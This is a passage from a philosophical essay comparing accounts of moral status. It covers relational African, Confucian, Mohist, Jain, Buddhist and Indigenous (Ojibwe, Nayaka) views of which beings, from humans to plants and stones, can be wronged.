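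Coates then argues that people can commune with plants and with the non-living parts of nature that sustain life. Many African environmental writers describe humans as members of a community that includes the natural world. The American philosopher Paul Taylor describes how someone who studies a single organism for a long time may come to care what happens to it and learn to see the world from its point of view. Coates concludes that plants have moral status, though less than sentient animals, and that soils and waters have less still.

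Metz could insist that solidarity means improving a life that matters to the one living it, which would exclude plants and rivers. As Coates acknowledges, the theory would then depart from the African writers who speak of community with nature. Metz would also have to give up the suggestion that mourners can commune with a corpse, since a corpse has no welfare either. Coates's version has a problem with artefacts. Sailors may care about an old ship for its own sake and think of the ship and its crew as "we", but few people would say that anyone could wrong the ship.

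### Whether the capacity is an individual trait

Metz offers his theory as an alternative to individualism. But he says that the ability to commune "by nature inheres" in people, and even a hermit keeps it. Ganya classes the theory with accounts based on rationality, since both give moral status to whatever has a certain property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the grounds of moral status treats the capacity to care as non-relational, which would probably support Ganya's classification for subjects of communal relationships.

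Metz answers that a communal capacity isn't intrinsic, because it makes essential reference to other beings. But in a footnote to his 2011 article, he allows that Kant might count as a relationalist, because Kant grounded moral status in the capacity to respect rational nature wherever one finds it. If Kant may be a relationalist, calling Metz's theory relational doesn't show much about how far it departs from the Western theories he criticises.

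A being's capacity to be an object of communal relationship, by contrast, depends partly on what human beings are like. If human beings evolved so that they could no longer sympathise with dogs, dogs would lose some or all of their moral status, although nothing about them had changed. No individualist would accept that, so this part of the theory really is relational. It also ranks the disabled girl above the dog and creates the puzzle about cute animals.

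Metz could avoid the alien problem by requiring only a capacity for communal relationship with some being. Martians who love each other would then have full moral status. He considered this change in 2011 and rejected it. Without the reference to human beings, an adult would have full moral status because she can love and be loved by someone, and this capacity would be hard to distinguish from a trait of her own.

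## Confucian accounts of persons, roles and graded concern

Metz gives a hermit full moral status because she could still take part in a relationship. Some interpreters of Confucius go further and say that her relationships make her a person, so without any she would not be one. Other Confucian texts point to traits that every human being has. Many of the best-known passages are about how far people should put their families before strangers, and strangers before animals, which is not quite the same question as who has moral status.

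### The sum of one's roles

The American philosophers Roger Ames and Henry Rosemont call their interpretation of the early Confucians "role ethics". *On Confucian Role Ethics*, a blog post by the philosopher Stephen Angle, quotes their description of human beings as "relational persons constituted by the roles they live".

Ames and Rosemont think that a woman who is a daughter, a wife, a teacher and a friend is the sum of these roles, which she lives with particular people, and that there is no further self beneath them. Most people would say instead that she has these roles and would still be herself if she lost them. The summary of Ames and Rosemont's book *Confucian Role Ethics* (2016) presents the role-based view as a challenge to the liberal idea of persons as separate, free and often self-interested.

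Rosemont took the idea literally. He wrote that he became a different person as his roles changed, for example when he married and when he became a father. This makes it hard to hold people responsible for their earlier actions. If a man borrows money and then marries, he still owes the money, even though on Rosemont's account he is no longer the person who borrowed it. A role ethicist could answer that a person is a whole life of roles, in which marriage begins a new stage. This answer would fit the *Analects*, the main collection of Confucius's sayings, in which he describes his own moral growth from the age of fifteen to seventy.

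In *Achieving Personal Identity in Confucian Role Ethics*, Ames (2010) contrasts human "beings" with human "becomings". He associates the ancient Greeks with the idea that each of us is a person from conception because each has a complete and permanent soul. The Confucians, he says, asked how a person becomes fully human. These are different questions, so someone could accept both answers. Role ethicists also tend to use "person" to mean a moral agent, so the claim that roles make someone a person doesn't settle which beings can be wronged.

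### Persons by degrees

Confucians name the qualities that people need to live their roles well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *ren*, or humaneness, means concern for other people in its narrow sense, and in its broad sense a whole ideal of character that includes wisdom, courage and devotion to one's parents. *Li*, or ritual propriety, first meant rites of sacrifice and later came to cover rules of conduct across social life. In the *Analects*, for example, Confucius is affable with junior officials at court and formal with senior ones.

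Jecker and Chung derive an account of personhood from these virtues. They say many Confucians think a person's moral worth lies in how well she performs her roles and relationships. On this view, *ren* is something she does with other people, and *li* is the form it takes. Since she can do this well or badly, and usually improves with practice, personhood comes in degrees and changes over her life. Some of the scholars they cite think a person is nothing more than her network of roles. Others, such as Herbert Fingarette, think she must also make a sincere effort to master *li*.

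Jecker and Chung define personhood as a superlative moral worth that includes a right not to be killed. But several of the writers they rely on seem to be describing how people become good. They quote Yu and Fan, for instance, as saying that people who don't cultivate virtue are little different from animals. This could be a reproach, like the Akan remark that a cruel man is not a person, but if it is a claim about moral status, it implies that lazy or selfish people have a weaker right not to be killed than kinder people do.

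The early texts give little support to that conclusion. In *Jin Xin I*, a chapter of the *Mencius* (James Legge's translation, Chinese Text Project), the fourth-century BC Confucian Mencius says that putting a single innocent person to death is contrary to benevolence, without adding that the person must have achieved anything. Elsewhere he says that Confucius and two other sages would have refused to kill one innocent person even to gain the whole world.

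Jecker and Chung apply their account to prenatal life. One of their sources, Kwon, thinks that human life acquires its value in relationships, and they suggest that a foetus may carry some weight as a future member of a family. They support this by saying that four of the five primary Confucian relationships are family ones, but only three on their list are: father and son, husband and wife, and elder and younger brother. The other two are ruler and subject, and friends. Another source, Fan, says that people become full persons by taking part in rites, at first passively and then actively, so on his view a newborn has barely begun to become one.

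This differs from Korsgaard's view that a foetus is already a person because of the kind of being it is. The implications for abortion are unclear. Jecker and Chung want international guidelines to mention the foetus's family ties, but they don't say how much these ties weigh against the pregnant woman's interests, or whether a foetus has less value if its family doesn't want it.

Singer and Fan also differ over non-living nature, such as rivers and mountains. Singer thinks that damming a river matters only because of its effects on conscious beings. Fan thinks that we can't appreciate the standing of either people or natural objects in isolation, and that humans should be nature's gardeners, so that both can flourish. This gives people a reason to look after a river beyond its usefulness to them. But gardeners can care about a garden without believing that they wrong the plants they pull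 up, so the comparison doesn't show that a river has moral status.

### The child at the well

Mencius's most famous argument begins with an individual's feelings. In the translation that Buckingham quotes in *Mencius and the Sprouts of Virtue*, Mencius says that anyone who suddenly saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm and compassion. He rules out three selfish explanations: that the onlooker hopes to win the favour of the child's parents, wants the praise of neighbours and friends, or merely dislikes the sound of the child's cries.

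Mencius concludes that everyone has the beginnings, or "sprouts", of four virtues:

- compassion, which can grow into *ren*;
- shame and dislike, which can grow into *yi*, or righteousness;
- deference, which can grow into *li*;
- approval and disapproval, which can grow into *zhi*, or wisdom.

Mengzi uses thought experiments to show that people have the first three sprouts. According to 1000-Word Philosophy's *Mengzi's Moral Psychology, Part 1* (2018), he didn't think he needed one for approval and disapproval, because his contemporaries already accepted that people have this ability. The sprouts can fail to grow, and in the University of Idaho's *The Book of Mencius*, the passage ends with a warning that people who don't develop them can't even care for their own parents, while people who do can care for everyone within the four seas.

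This is awkward for role ethics. The onlooker has the sprouts before she has done anything to cultivate them, and the child needn't be her relative, pupil or neighbour. A role ethicist can reply that the sprouts become virtues only in family life, and Mencius probably thought so too. But then she must already have something for family life to develop, much as Gyekye argued that someone must already exist to acquire a good character.

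Mencius rules out the wish to please the child's parents as the onlooker's motive, so the concern is apparently for the child's own sake, which is how people respond to a being with moral status. But he tells the story to show what human beings are like, and he doesn't explain what about the child makes her matter.

### Xunzi's ranking

Xunzi, a Confucian of the third century BC, disagreed with Mencius about human nature, which he considered bad until education corrects it. But he too distinguished humans by a trait. In a passage Zhao translates in *From Aristotle to Xunzi*, water and fire have *qi*, the energy or stuff that things are made of, but no life. Grass and trees have life but no awareness, and birds and beasts have awareness but no *yi*, which Zhao translates as a sense of propriety. Humans have all four and so are "the noblest under heaven".

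Aristotle had ranked plants, animals and humans much as Xunzi did, though their societies had no contact. The British historian of science Joseph Needham thought it typical of Chinese thought that Xunzi set humans apart by their sense of justice (*yi*) rather than by reason, as Aristotle did. Zhao doubts that the contrast is so sharp. Xunzi thought that people act on *yi* when the heart-mind, which both thinks and feels, considers whether to satisfy a desire. This involves reasoning, and Aristotle thought that reason makes people capable of virtue.

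Xunzi then asks why oxen and horses serve humans, who are weaker than oxen and slower than horses. He answers, in the Chinese text on Stanford University's *XÚNZĬ 荀子*, that humans can form communities because they divide roles among themselves, and that these divisions work because humans have *yi*. Roles are therefore essential to human success, but they seem to depend on a capacity that humans have and animals lack, which puts Xunzi closer to Metz than to Rosemont on this point.

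It is less clear that he is ranking beings by moral status. He explains why humans are noble and why they can control animals, but he doesn't say in this passage whether anyone can wrong an ox. A being could be less noble than a human and still have a claim not to suffer needlessly.

### Kin, people and creatures

In *Jin Xin I* Mencius distinguishes three attitudes. A good person feels affection for parents, is humane to people in general, and is kind to creatures. Scholars call this graded concern, or love with distinctions. Legge renders the attitude to creatures as "kind to them, but not loving". The Chinese word for creatures, *wu*, can also mean "things". Mencius uses a different verb for each attitude, so a good person's concern for a stranger differs from her affection for her mother in kind as well as in strength.

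Mozi, who lived in the fifth century BC, rejected the idea that people should favour their own. His followers, the Mohists, became the Confucians' main rivals. Mozi wanted to replace partiality with *jian'ai*, which translators render as "universal love", "impartial caring" or "inclusive care". In *The Growing Scope of Jian 兼*, Defoort (2005) questions the usual assumption that the three chapters on *jian'ai* in the *Mozi* express more or less the same view.

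In the Chinese Text Project's *Universal Love I* and the two chapters that follow, Mozi blames disorder on partiality. A thief loves his own household and no other, so he steals from others to enrich his own, and feudal lords invade each other's states for the same reason. If people regarded other families as they regard their own, he argues, nobody would steal, childless old people would have someone to support them, and orphans would have someone to raise them.

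Mozi imagines a man leaving for a war from which he may not return. The man can entrust his family to a friend who cares for others as he does for himself, or to one who thinks such care is impossible and lets his friends go hungry. Mozi says that even people who object to universal love would choose the first friend, so their choice would contradict what they say.

The second friend is a caricature, however, because no Confucian recommends letting a friend starve. A fairer test would offer the soldier someone who feeds his own children first and his friend's children next. The soldier might still prefer an impartial guardian, but he could consistently want impartiality from a guardian while putting his own children first himself.

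Mozi's opponents also asked whether universal love would make people bad sons. He answered that a good son wants others to treat his parents well, and that the best way to achieve this is to treat other people's parents well first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Mencius* describes his ideal as young people giving everyone of their parents' generation the devotion they would give their own parents. Yet his argument appeals to the son's special concern for his own parents, which a fully impartial son wouldn't have.

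In the *Mencius*, a Mohist named Yi Zhi, who had given his parents a lavish burial, explains that people should love everyone equally but begin with their parents. Mencius asks whether he really believes that a man feels no more affection for his brother's child than for a neighbour's, and accuses him of giving morality two roots. The blog post *Normative Theory in the Mencius* interprets this as a complaint about psychology, since the Mohists wanted people to be both devoted to their families and impartial but didn't explain how one grows out of the other. Mencius also wanted people to care about everyone, but he thought that such care had to grow from love of family.

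Thinkers in ancient China argued about impartiality long before anyone there read Bentham or Kant, though neither side in the dispute denied that strangers matter.

### How much someone matters and who owes her what

A daughter's duty to put her mother first doesn't give her mother a higher moral status than anyone else, just as a parent's special duties to her own child don't give that child a higher status. Graded concern for kin is therefore compatible with the equality of all human beings.

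Someone asks Mencius what would have happened if the father of the sage-king Shun had murdered a man. Mencius says that the minister of justice would have arrested him, and that Shun could not have forbidden it. But Shun would have regarded giving up his throne "as throwing away a worn-out sandal", and would have carried his father off in secret and lived happily with him by the sea. This may seem unfair to the victim's family, but Mencius doesn't suggest that the life of a king's father is worth more than anyone else's. Shun's duty to protect his father comes from being his son, and the minister has no such duty.

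For Mencius, whose parents come first depends on who is acting, but every good person should put human beings before animals. He also withholds *ren* from creatures altogether. This looks like a difference in moral status. Someone could try to explain it instead as loyalty among human beings, but that explanation would face the difficulties McMahan finds in treating a species as a family.

The same distinction is a problem for Jecker and Chung's argument about prenatal life. Grandparents may have a reason to care about a foetus because it is their future grandchild, but that doesn't by itself give a reason to doctors and governments, who are the main audience for guidelines on abortion care.

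### One body with tiles and stones

Nearly two thousand years later, the Confucian philosopher Wang Yangming extended the story of the well in his "Inquiry on the Great Learning". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wang Yangming*, a disciple recorded the "Inquiry" in 1527.

In *Selections from the Writings of Wang Yangming*, Wang says that a man who is alarmed for the child at the well forms "one body" with the child through his humanity, or *ren*. Wang considers the objection that the man feels this only because the child belongs to his own species, and answers that he also can't bear the frightened cries of birds and animals about to be slaughtered. Shared sentience doesn't fully explain his response either, because he feels pity when he sees broken plants, which are alive but not sentient, and regret when he sees shattered tiles and stones, which are not alive.

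Philosophers still propose species, sentience and life as criteria for moral status, and Wang denies that any of them marks the limit of a humane person's concern. But he is describing that person's feelings, and someone can regret a smashed roof tile because it was well made or because the waste is sad, without believing that anyone has wronged the tile. Wang also describes a different feeling at each stage, and regret is much weaker than alarm.

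Forming one body with everything does not require treating everything equally. Jecker and Chung quote "Wang", apparently Wang Yangming, as saying that people love both animals and plants but can bear to feed plants to animals. Wang adds that people love both human beings and animals but can bear to kill animals to feed their parents, perform sacrifices and entertain guests. The word "bear" suggests that killing an animal is a real loss. But entertaining guests is not a matter of survival, and Metz's rule against sacrificing an animal's urgent interests for trivial human ones might well forbid killing animals for that purpose.

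### Failed roles and missing ones

In *Role Ethics and Criticism*, Angle raises the problem of how anyone can judge a role, or the way someone lives it, if people are the sum of their roles. If being a good parent just meant doing what other parents do, people in a society of bad parents would learn to be bad ones.

Angle imagines a man called Stan who bullies his family, cheats on his wife, flatters his bosses and ignores his neighbours. Stan earns a good salary and thinks he is a good husband and father. Ames would probably say that Stan's relationships lack harmony, growth or meaning. Stan could reply that he has no interest in those things and only wants to go on being a good father. Angle suspects that the criticism depends on a prior commitment to interdependence, which would then provide the ethical standards that role ethics derives from roles.

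Several readers defended Ames and Rosemont in the comments. One argued that being a parent offers goods that nobody can get any other way, and that Stan is missing them. On this view, asking for a more meaningful relationship is like asking musicians to play with more energy, which brings out more of what is already in the music. Another said that people learn to value interdependence by living in roles, so they needn't value it beforehand.

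These replies work fairly well against Stan, whose family can tell him what he is missing, but less well when the role itself is at fault. Many societies have expected wives to obey their husbands, and an obedient wife may perform that role superbly. To criticise the role, someone has to say what it does to her, most naturally by appealing to interests she has as a human being.

Role ethics also has difficulty with people who have no roles. Taken strictly, it implies that someone who cuts every tie stops being a person but is still a living human being. Mencius didn't treat such people as beyond morality. He blamed a man named Chen Zhong for disowning his relatives and his ruler, which would make no sense if Chen no longer had any duties. Role ethicists could say that Chen is still a son, however badly he behaves. The same answer covers hermits and orphans, since they also had parents.

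But an orphan's role as the child of dead parents doesn't give anyone living a duty to feed her. Mozi praises the ancient King Wen, whom Mencius also revered, for making sure that orphans and childless old people had support. A role ethicist can say that King Wen owed them this because he was their ruler. If the orphan crosses a border and meets only strangers, the role ethicist could add that host and guest are roles too. But then anyone who meets her has a role towards her simply because she is there and needs help.

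## Jain and Buddhist accounts of living and sentient beings

A Jain monk watches where he steps to avoid crushing insects, because he believes that they have souls and can feel. Jains and Buddhists have long based their concern for other creatures on what those creatures are like, regardless of kinship or other social ties. But they disagree about whether any creature has a lasting self.

### The living soul

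Jains follow the teaching of Mahavira, an older contemporary of the Buddha. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jaina Philosophy* (2023), they believe that a permanent self, or *jiva*, inhabits every living being, and that its true nature is unobstructed consciousness. They regard karma as very fine matter that sticks to the self and clouds its awareness. When a body dies, the self moves into another, whether of a human being, a bird or a plant.

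The *Canonical Text on Behavior*, a Jain scripture from about the fourth or third century BC, already warns monks against violence to beings with bodies of earth. That was more than seven hundred years before Boethius wrote his definition of a person. Jains classify living beings by how many senses they have:

| Senses | Sense added | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| One | Touch | Plants; beings with bodies of earth, water, fire or air |
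| Two | Taste | Worms, leeches, molluscs |
| Three | Smell | Ants, termites, millipedes |
| Four | Sight | Bees, flies, butterflies, scorpions |
| Five | Hearing | Fish, reptiles, birds, mammals, human beings, gods, demons |

In the Jain account, some five-sensed beings also have an intellect. One-sensed beings can't see, hear or think, but they can feel pleasure and pain in a crude way. Every plant and animal has a self. A stone may or may not have one, and a stone without a self can't suffer.

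The classification determines how much demerit a person acquires by harming a being. Lay people should avoid harming anything with two or more senses. Monks and nuns should avoid harming one-sensed beings too, so they can't cook. Lay followers cook for them, and partly make up for the harm done in cooking by keeping the monks and nuns alive.

The number of senses might matter partly because killing a being with more senses destroys more "vitalities". The International School for Jain Studies' *ISJS Jainism Study Notes E5 Vol 01* lists these for each kind of being. A plant has four: touch, bodily strength, breathing and a span of life. A five-sensed being, such as a dog, can have as many as ten.

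This need not mean that the dog has a higher moral status. Its self has the same nature as the fern's, so a Jain could say that both have an equal claim not to be harmed but the dog has more to lose. Singer can put a woman's life before a rabbit's for a similar reason. Jains also count as many senses in a fish as in a human being, so anyone who wants to rank people higher has to appeal to something else, such as the intellect.

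It is less obvious that the monk owes his restraint to the insect. The *Canonical Text* says violence is bad for him because it binds him and keeps him from enlightenment. On its own, this resembles Kant's argument that cruelty to animals corrupts the people who practise it, but Kant classed animals as things, while Jains believe the insect has a self like the monk's. The monk's demerit also depends on what kind of being he harms, which would be odd if the harm to the victim didn't matter. Later Jain texts gave more weight to intention, so a monk could be forgiven for unintended harm.

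Having a self and having senses are both intrinsic properties, so the Jain view is a form of individualism about moral status. In one respect it is more individualist than Kant's or Bentham's. The *Treatise on What There Is*, a systematic work from about AD 150 to 400, recommends a set of contemplations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two of these are that each individual is isolated and that an embodied self's relationships are temporary and not real. Both differ greatly from Mbiti's "I am, because we are". Jainism, which is about two and a half thousand years old, is therefore a counterexample to the contrast between an individualist West and a relational rest of the world.

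The Jain criterion doesn't depend on rational agency. Jains think people can harm a fern, even though it can't reason about what to do or enter an agreement. Jains also don't hold up self-reliance as a social ideal, since their monks and nuns depend on other people for every meal.

There is no good evidence that ferns or drops of water feel anything, and the Jain account is also unreliable on the details about animals, since most ants can see. Someone could correct the biology and still hold that any being with feelings has a claim on others. She would protect far fewer beings than a Jain monk does, but she would be disagreeing with him about which beings can feel.

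### Beings without a lasting self

Early Buddhist texts use four general terms for living beings. According to *On the (In)sentience and Buddha-nature of Plants* (2024), all four imply a mind that can feel pleasure and pain. The ideal in Mahayana Buddhism is the bodhisattva, who vows to become a Buddha and to stay in the cycle of rebirth until every sentient being is free from suffering.

Buddhists deny that sentient beings have a permanent self. An old Buddhist text compares a person to a lamp that burns all night. The flame at midnight is not the flame that burned at dusk, but people speak of one light for convenience. In the same way, "person" is a convenient name for a series of bodily and mental events in which earlier events cause later ones. Buddhist philosophers say that persons exist conventionally but not ultimately.

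Jain philosophers objected that nobody could then be responsible for anything, because the person who did a deed would no longer exist when its consequences arrived. Buddhists can reply that causal links between the earlier and later events are enough. People hold an old man responsible for what he did in his youth, though his body and mind have changed almost completely since.

### Shantideva's argument

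The Indian monk Shantideva, who lived some time between the late seventh and mid-eighth centuries, wrote the *Bodhicaryavatara*, a poem about how to live as a bodhisattva. In its eighth chapter, he observes that he and other people dislike suffering equally, and asks what is so special about him that he should protect only himself (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Śāntideva*).

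Shantideva argues that an egoist should care about other people's suffering even though it doesn't hurt her. Her own future suffering doesn't hurt her now either, yet she takes precautions against it. If she says that each sufferer should look after their own pain, he replies that the hand protects the foot, although the foot's pain isn't the hand's.

He then denies that suffering belongs to anyone. A person is like a queue or an army, which is nothing over and above the people in it. Sufferings have no owners, and people must prevent them "simply because they are suffering". The argument goes roughly as follows:

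1. Everyone agrees that suffering is bad and should be prevented, at least in their own case.
2. Someone who gives priority to her own future suffering needs a reason, and the obvious one is that it will belong to her.
3. Persons don't ultimately exist, so suffering doesn't ultimately belong to anyone.
4. Therefore she has no good reason to give priority to her own suffering.
5. Therefore people should try to prevent all suffering or none, and since everyone agrees that it should be prevented, they should try to prevent all of it.

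The British philosopher Derek Parfit defended a similar connection between personal identity and concern for others in 1984. Scholars are unsure who first made the Buddhist argument. A shorter and probably earlier version of the poem survives, and Garfield, Jenkins and Priest (2014) say that the verses on ownerless suffering appear to be later additions by an anonymous editor. The encyclopedia entry suggests that Shantideva himself probably wrote them.

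### Whether suffering needs a sufferer

Paul Williams, a British scholar of Buddhism, argued in his book *Altruism and Reality* that this reasoning would destroy the bodhisattva's way of life. If persons exist even conventionally, he thinks, people can still be selfish, because anyone who can tell herself apart from someone else can put herself first. To rule out selfishness, Shantideva would have to deny that persons exist in any sense. But then a bodhisattva couldn't tell who was suffering and wouldn't know whom to help.

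Williams also thinks that suffering without a subject makes no sense, because a pain has to hurt someone. On one analysis he offers, talk of a pain really describes a state that somebody is in. Perhaps there can't be a pain without someone in pain, just as there can't be a limp without someone who limps.

In *The Reality of Altruism* (2000), the American philosopher Mark Siderits defends Shantideva. He accepts that persons exist conventionally and that, at this level, every pain belongs to some sentient being, so a bodhisattva can tell who needs help. But he thinks people group events into persons only because it is useful. For example, a small child doesn't care when her parents warn her that she will be sorry tomorrow. Once she learns to think of tomorrow's child as herself, she avoids a good deal of pain. If the purpose of the convention is to reduce suffering, people should not let it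 stop them from reducing the suffering of others.

Siderits replies to the objection that pain needs a subject by arguing that the ordinary idea of pain combines two ideas that don't fit together well. One is that pain is whatever makes an organism try to escape harm. Pain in this sense does need an organism, but it is only the workings of that organism's body and isn't ultimately real either. The other is that pain is a feeling whose whole nature is to hurt, and nothing in that nature seems to require an owner. Siderits (2000), in *Reply to Paul Williams*, adds that people who practise insight meditation would insist that there can be pains without subjects.

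Such reports are weak evidence, because a meditator might lose the sense of being a self and still be the one in pain. Siderits concedes that the argument fails if pains ultimately need subjects. He also doubts that anyone can in the end reduce persons to impersonal events, so he defends Shantideva's reasoning from premises he doesn't fully accept.

Even if pains can exist without subjects, it isn't clear that anyone has a duty to prevent them. Harris (2011), in *Does Anātman Rationally Entail Altruism?*, imagines a world in which each moment of suffering is unconnected to any other mental event. He has no intuition that anyone ought to do something about it. Most people think that suffering should be prevented, but perhaps only because they think it happens to lasting individuals. They also think that people may put themselves first to some extent. Harris objects that Shantideva uses the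 denial of the self to discredit this belief in self-priority, but not the belief that suffering should be prevented.

If Shantideva answers that causal connections make future suffering matter, an egoist can reply that her connections with her own future are the closest she has. If he says that persons are only a fiction, she can ask why she should care about anyone's future, including her own. These replies seem to be a serious problem for the argument as a proof. They are less of a problem for someone who already believes that suffering is bad wherever it occurs, because she can still use the denial of a self to question her habit of favouring herself.

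Harris suggests that the verses may have been meditation exercises rather than a proof. Wetlesen (2002), in *Did Śāntideva Destroy the Bodhisattva Path?*, questions Williams's assumption that the conventional idea of a person must be individualistic. According to Harris, Wetlesen instead reads Shantideva as treating other selves as part of one's own. That reading would bring Shantideva closer to the relationalists, but Harris doubts that these verses support it.

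### What becomes of moral status

On a more straightforward reading, Shantideva is neither a relationalist nor quite an individualist. He holds that suffering matters because of how it feels, whatever community the sufferer belongs to, and that it would matter even if it belonged to no individual self. But moral status belongs to beings, and in his view no beings ultimately exist, so he can say that sentient beings have moral status only at the conventional level.

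If the boundaries between persons are only a convenience, it is harder for Shantideva to explain why full moral status should protect anyone from being harmed for the benefit of others. It is unclear why hurting one person to spare another worse pain would be any different from having painful dental work to prevent a worse toothache. In another work, Shantideva says that a bodhisattva must sometimes cause a small suffering to prevent a great one. But the sacrifices he considers are the bodhisattva's own, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he never explicitly discusses harming one person to save another.

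Shantideva belonged to the Madhyamaka school, whose members hold that nothing has an intrinsic nature, because everything depends on other things. They apply this doctrine equally to pains, tables and friendships, so it gives no special support to the view that relationships are the basis of moral status, though a critic of Western individualism might claim Shantideva as an ally because of it.

### The value of a human birth

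Jains believe that only human beings can achieve liberation from rebirth. Gods are happier, but they can't achieve it as gods. Buddhists too have traditionally thought of a human birth as a rare opportunity that nobody should waste.

Neither belief implies that only human beings can be wronged. Jains try not to harm even the minute beings they call *nigodas*, which have little hope of liberation, so a being's protection can't depend on its prospects of liberation. Killing a human being could still be worse, because the victim would lose the opportunity for liberation that a human birth offers, as well as her life.

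Shantideva also ranks lives in a verse about self-sacrifice. He says a bodhisattva should not give up his life for someone less compassionate, but should do so for someone whose compassion equals his own, since there would then be no overall loss. He is apparently comparing how much good each would go on to do. A rescuer might save a doctor first for the same reason without believing the doctor had a higher moral status than anyone else.

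### Plants, tiles and dust

Buddhists have disagreed about which living things are sentient. Some of the oldest Buddhist texts include plants among living beings, and one list of animate beings begins with grasses and trees. Monastic texts also describe plants as having one faculty, much as Jains describe them as having one sense. But Buddhism A to Z, an online guide, says that killing a plant doesn't break the first precept, the rule against taking life, although the Buddha discouraged people from damaging plants unnecessarily.

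The scholar Lambert Schmithausen argued in 1991 that the earliest Buddhists probably saw plants as a borderline case, not sentient in the way animals are but perhaps not wholly insentient. He returned to the subject in a lecture that became *Plants in Early Buddhism and the Far Eastern Idea of the Buddha-Nature*. Excluding plants from the rule against killing made life easier, since people who can't harm plants can hardly farm or cook. That would explain why Buddhists excluded them, but it isn't evidence that plants can't feel.

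Many Mahayana Buddhists believed that every sentient being has Buddha-nature, the inherent nature of a Buddha. In China, some Buddhists came to believe that plants, stones, tiles and even particles of dust have it too. Sharf, in *On the Buddha-nature of Insentient Things*, dates the spread of this new doctrine to the seventh and eighth centuries.

The doctrine's best-known defender was Zhanran (711–782), a patriarch of the Tiantai school. In *Zhanran's Doctrine of "the Buddha-nature of Insentient Beings"*, Tong (2017) writes that he criticised the idea that Buddha-nature is a substance only sentient beings can have. Zhanran thought it pervades everything, so nothing can lack it. *The Liberation of Matter* connects this with the Tiantai belief that sentient and insentient things include one another, so that a stone is never merely an object for someone else to observe.

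Many scholars think Zhanran was contradicting earlier scripture. The *Nirvana Sutra*, one of his main authorities, denies that walls, tiles and stones have Buddha-nature. The thesis *“Buddha-Nature” (Foxing 佛性) in Zhanranʼs (湛然) Adamantine Scalpel Treatise* instead interprets his view as a natural extension of that sutra and the *Lotus Sutra*.

Zhanran's view is more relational than the Jain one, because he denies that Buddha-nature is something each being contains separately. But the relation holds among all things, including those nobody has ever seen, so it has little in common with the ties of family and community that African and Confucian philosophers describe. His claim that a stone has Buddha-nature is about awakening, and doesn't imply that the stone can suffer or that anyone could wrong it. If Buddha-nature were enough for moral status, a roof tile would have moral status as surely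 as a child does, and anyone choosing between them would need some other reason to save the child.

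## Indigenous accounts of land, rivers and animals as kin

Many Indigenous peoples count certain animals, rivers, mountains or stones among their relatives, and think they owe these relatives something in return for what they receive. In the 1930s, the American anthropologist Irving Hallowell asked an old Ojibwe man in Canada whether all the stones around them were alive. The man thought for a long while and said, "No! But some are." His answer was more selective than Zhanran's belief that every stone has Buddha-nature. The Ojibwe, the Nayaka of South India and the Māori of New Zealand have all counted such things as relatives, but they differ about what makes something a relative or a person.

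### Ojibwe grandfathers

In *Ojibwa Ontology, Behavior, and World View*, Hallowell (1960) used the term "other-than-human persons" for beings such as the sun, the four winds and the Thunder Birds, who bring thunder and lightning. The Ojibwe he knew called these beings "our grandfathers". One man told him about sitting out a storm with an elderly couple. After a clap of thunder, the husband asked his wife whether she had heard what was said, and she said she hadn't caught it.

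Hallowell asked about stones because Ojibwe grammar puts them in the same noun class as people. Europeans labelled this class "animate" and the other "inanimate", but the animate class also includes kettles and pipes. He concluded that Ojibwe speakers didn't see stones in general as alive, but thought some might be and relied on experience to find out which. The man who answered his question had watched a big round stone roll around a ceremonial tent behind his father, who was leading the rite. Even then, people attributed the movement to the father's power, not to the stone's own will.

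On Hallowell's account, all persons share an enduring inner part with sentience, will, memory and speech. Their outward form can change, so a Thunder Bird may look like a bird or a woman, and a sorcerer may travel as a bear. Human beings have less power than the grandfathers but are not a different kind of being.

The view that persons have an inner part that feels and wills is surprisingly close to individualism about moral status, because having such a part is an intrinsic property. The Yukaghir of Siberia seem to hold a similar view. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology, they regard animals, trees and rivers as people because these have souls that make them sentient, and deny that stones and skis are people. If Hallowell is right, kinship and gift exchange determine how Ojibwe persons should treat one another, but not which beings are persons.

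In *If Not all Stones Are Alive…*, Harvey (2017) interprets the old man's answer more relationally. He thinks a being of any species becomes a person by acting personably, which means following the manners of a community that includes more than humans. But he also writes that persons don't have to be good, so he can't mean that a being with bad manners stops being a person. Perhaps he means that persons are the beings who are expected to follow these manners. It is hard to choose between these interpretations because Hallowell pieced his definition together from stories, conversations and behaviour, and acknowledged that the Ojibwe had not themselves stated it in abstract terms.

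He is clearer about how the Ojibwe thought they should treat animals. They could kill for food but had to do it properly. In spring, hunters spoke to bears in their dens, asked them to come out to be killed, and apologised. Anyone who was careless or cruel risked offending the "masters" of the species, other-than-human persons who could withhold game and let people starve.

If the masters' anger were the only reason to avoid cruelty, hunters would owe this duty to the masters, much as people owe it to a neighbour not to burst his football. The apology makes more sense if hunters also thought they owed something to the bear. Hallowell also heard of a man who fell ill because he had tortured a windigo, a cannibal giant, after killing it. People had to kill windigos to protect themselves, but apparently it was still wrong to treat them cruelly.

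### Nayaka sharing

The Nayaka are a hunter-gatherer people of the Nilgiri region. When the anthropologist Nurit Bird-David lived among them in 1978–79, fewer than 70 of them occupied five small sites in the forest. They expected one another to share with whoever was present and used kinship terms for anyone they regularly shared with, including her.

In *“Animism” Revisited*, Bird-David (1999) argues that the Nayaka extended the same practice to other species and to things. They used the word *devaru* for beings that she calls "superpersons". A woman named Devi said that a stone "came towards her" while she was digging for roots, and she brought it home to live with her. The Nayaka said another stone had jumped onto a woman's lap. They regarded these particular stones as *devaru*, but not the many others nearby.

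The same was true of elephants. An elephant that walked harmlessly between the huts at night, or looked a man straight in the eye, was a devaru. But when a man called Kungan heard a lone, dangerous elephant, he kept away and called it simply an elephant. When another elephant trampled two huts, people at first called it simply an elephant too. Months later, some devaru said they had caused the damage because the Nayaka had departed from custom.

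The devaru gave this explanation at a gathering where men in trance spoke as devaru. Each settlement held one of these two-day gatherings every year or so. The devaru complained about the hospitality, and the Nayaka apologised for not giving more. The Nayaka also asked for cures and complained that the devaru were not taking proper care of them. Everyone then shared a meal and scattered some of the food for the devaru.

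The Victorian anthropologist Edward Tylor thought that people in Indigenous societies mistake things for persons, as he believed children do. Bird-David thinks this gets the order wrong. In her view, the Nayaka befriended a stone before they considered it a person. Sharing with the stone made it a relative, and being a relative made it a person.

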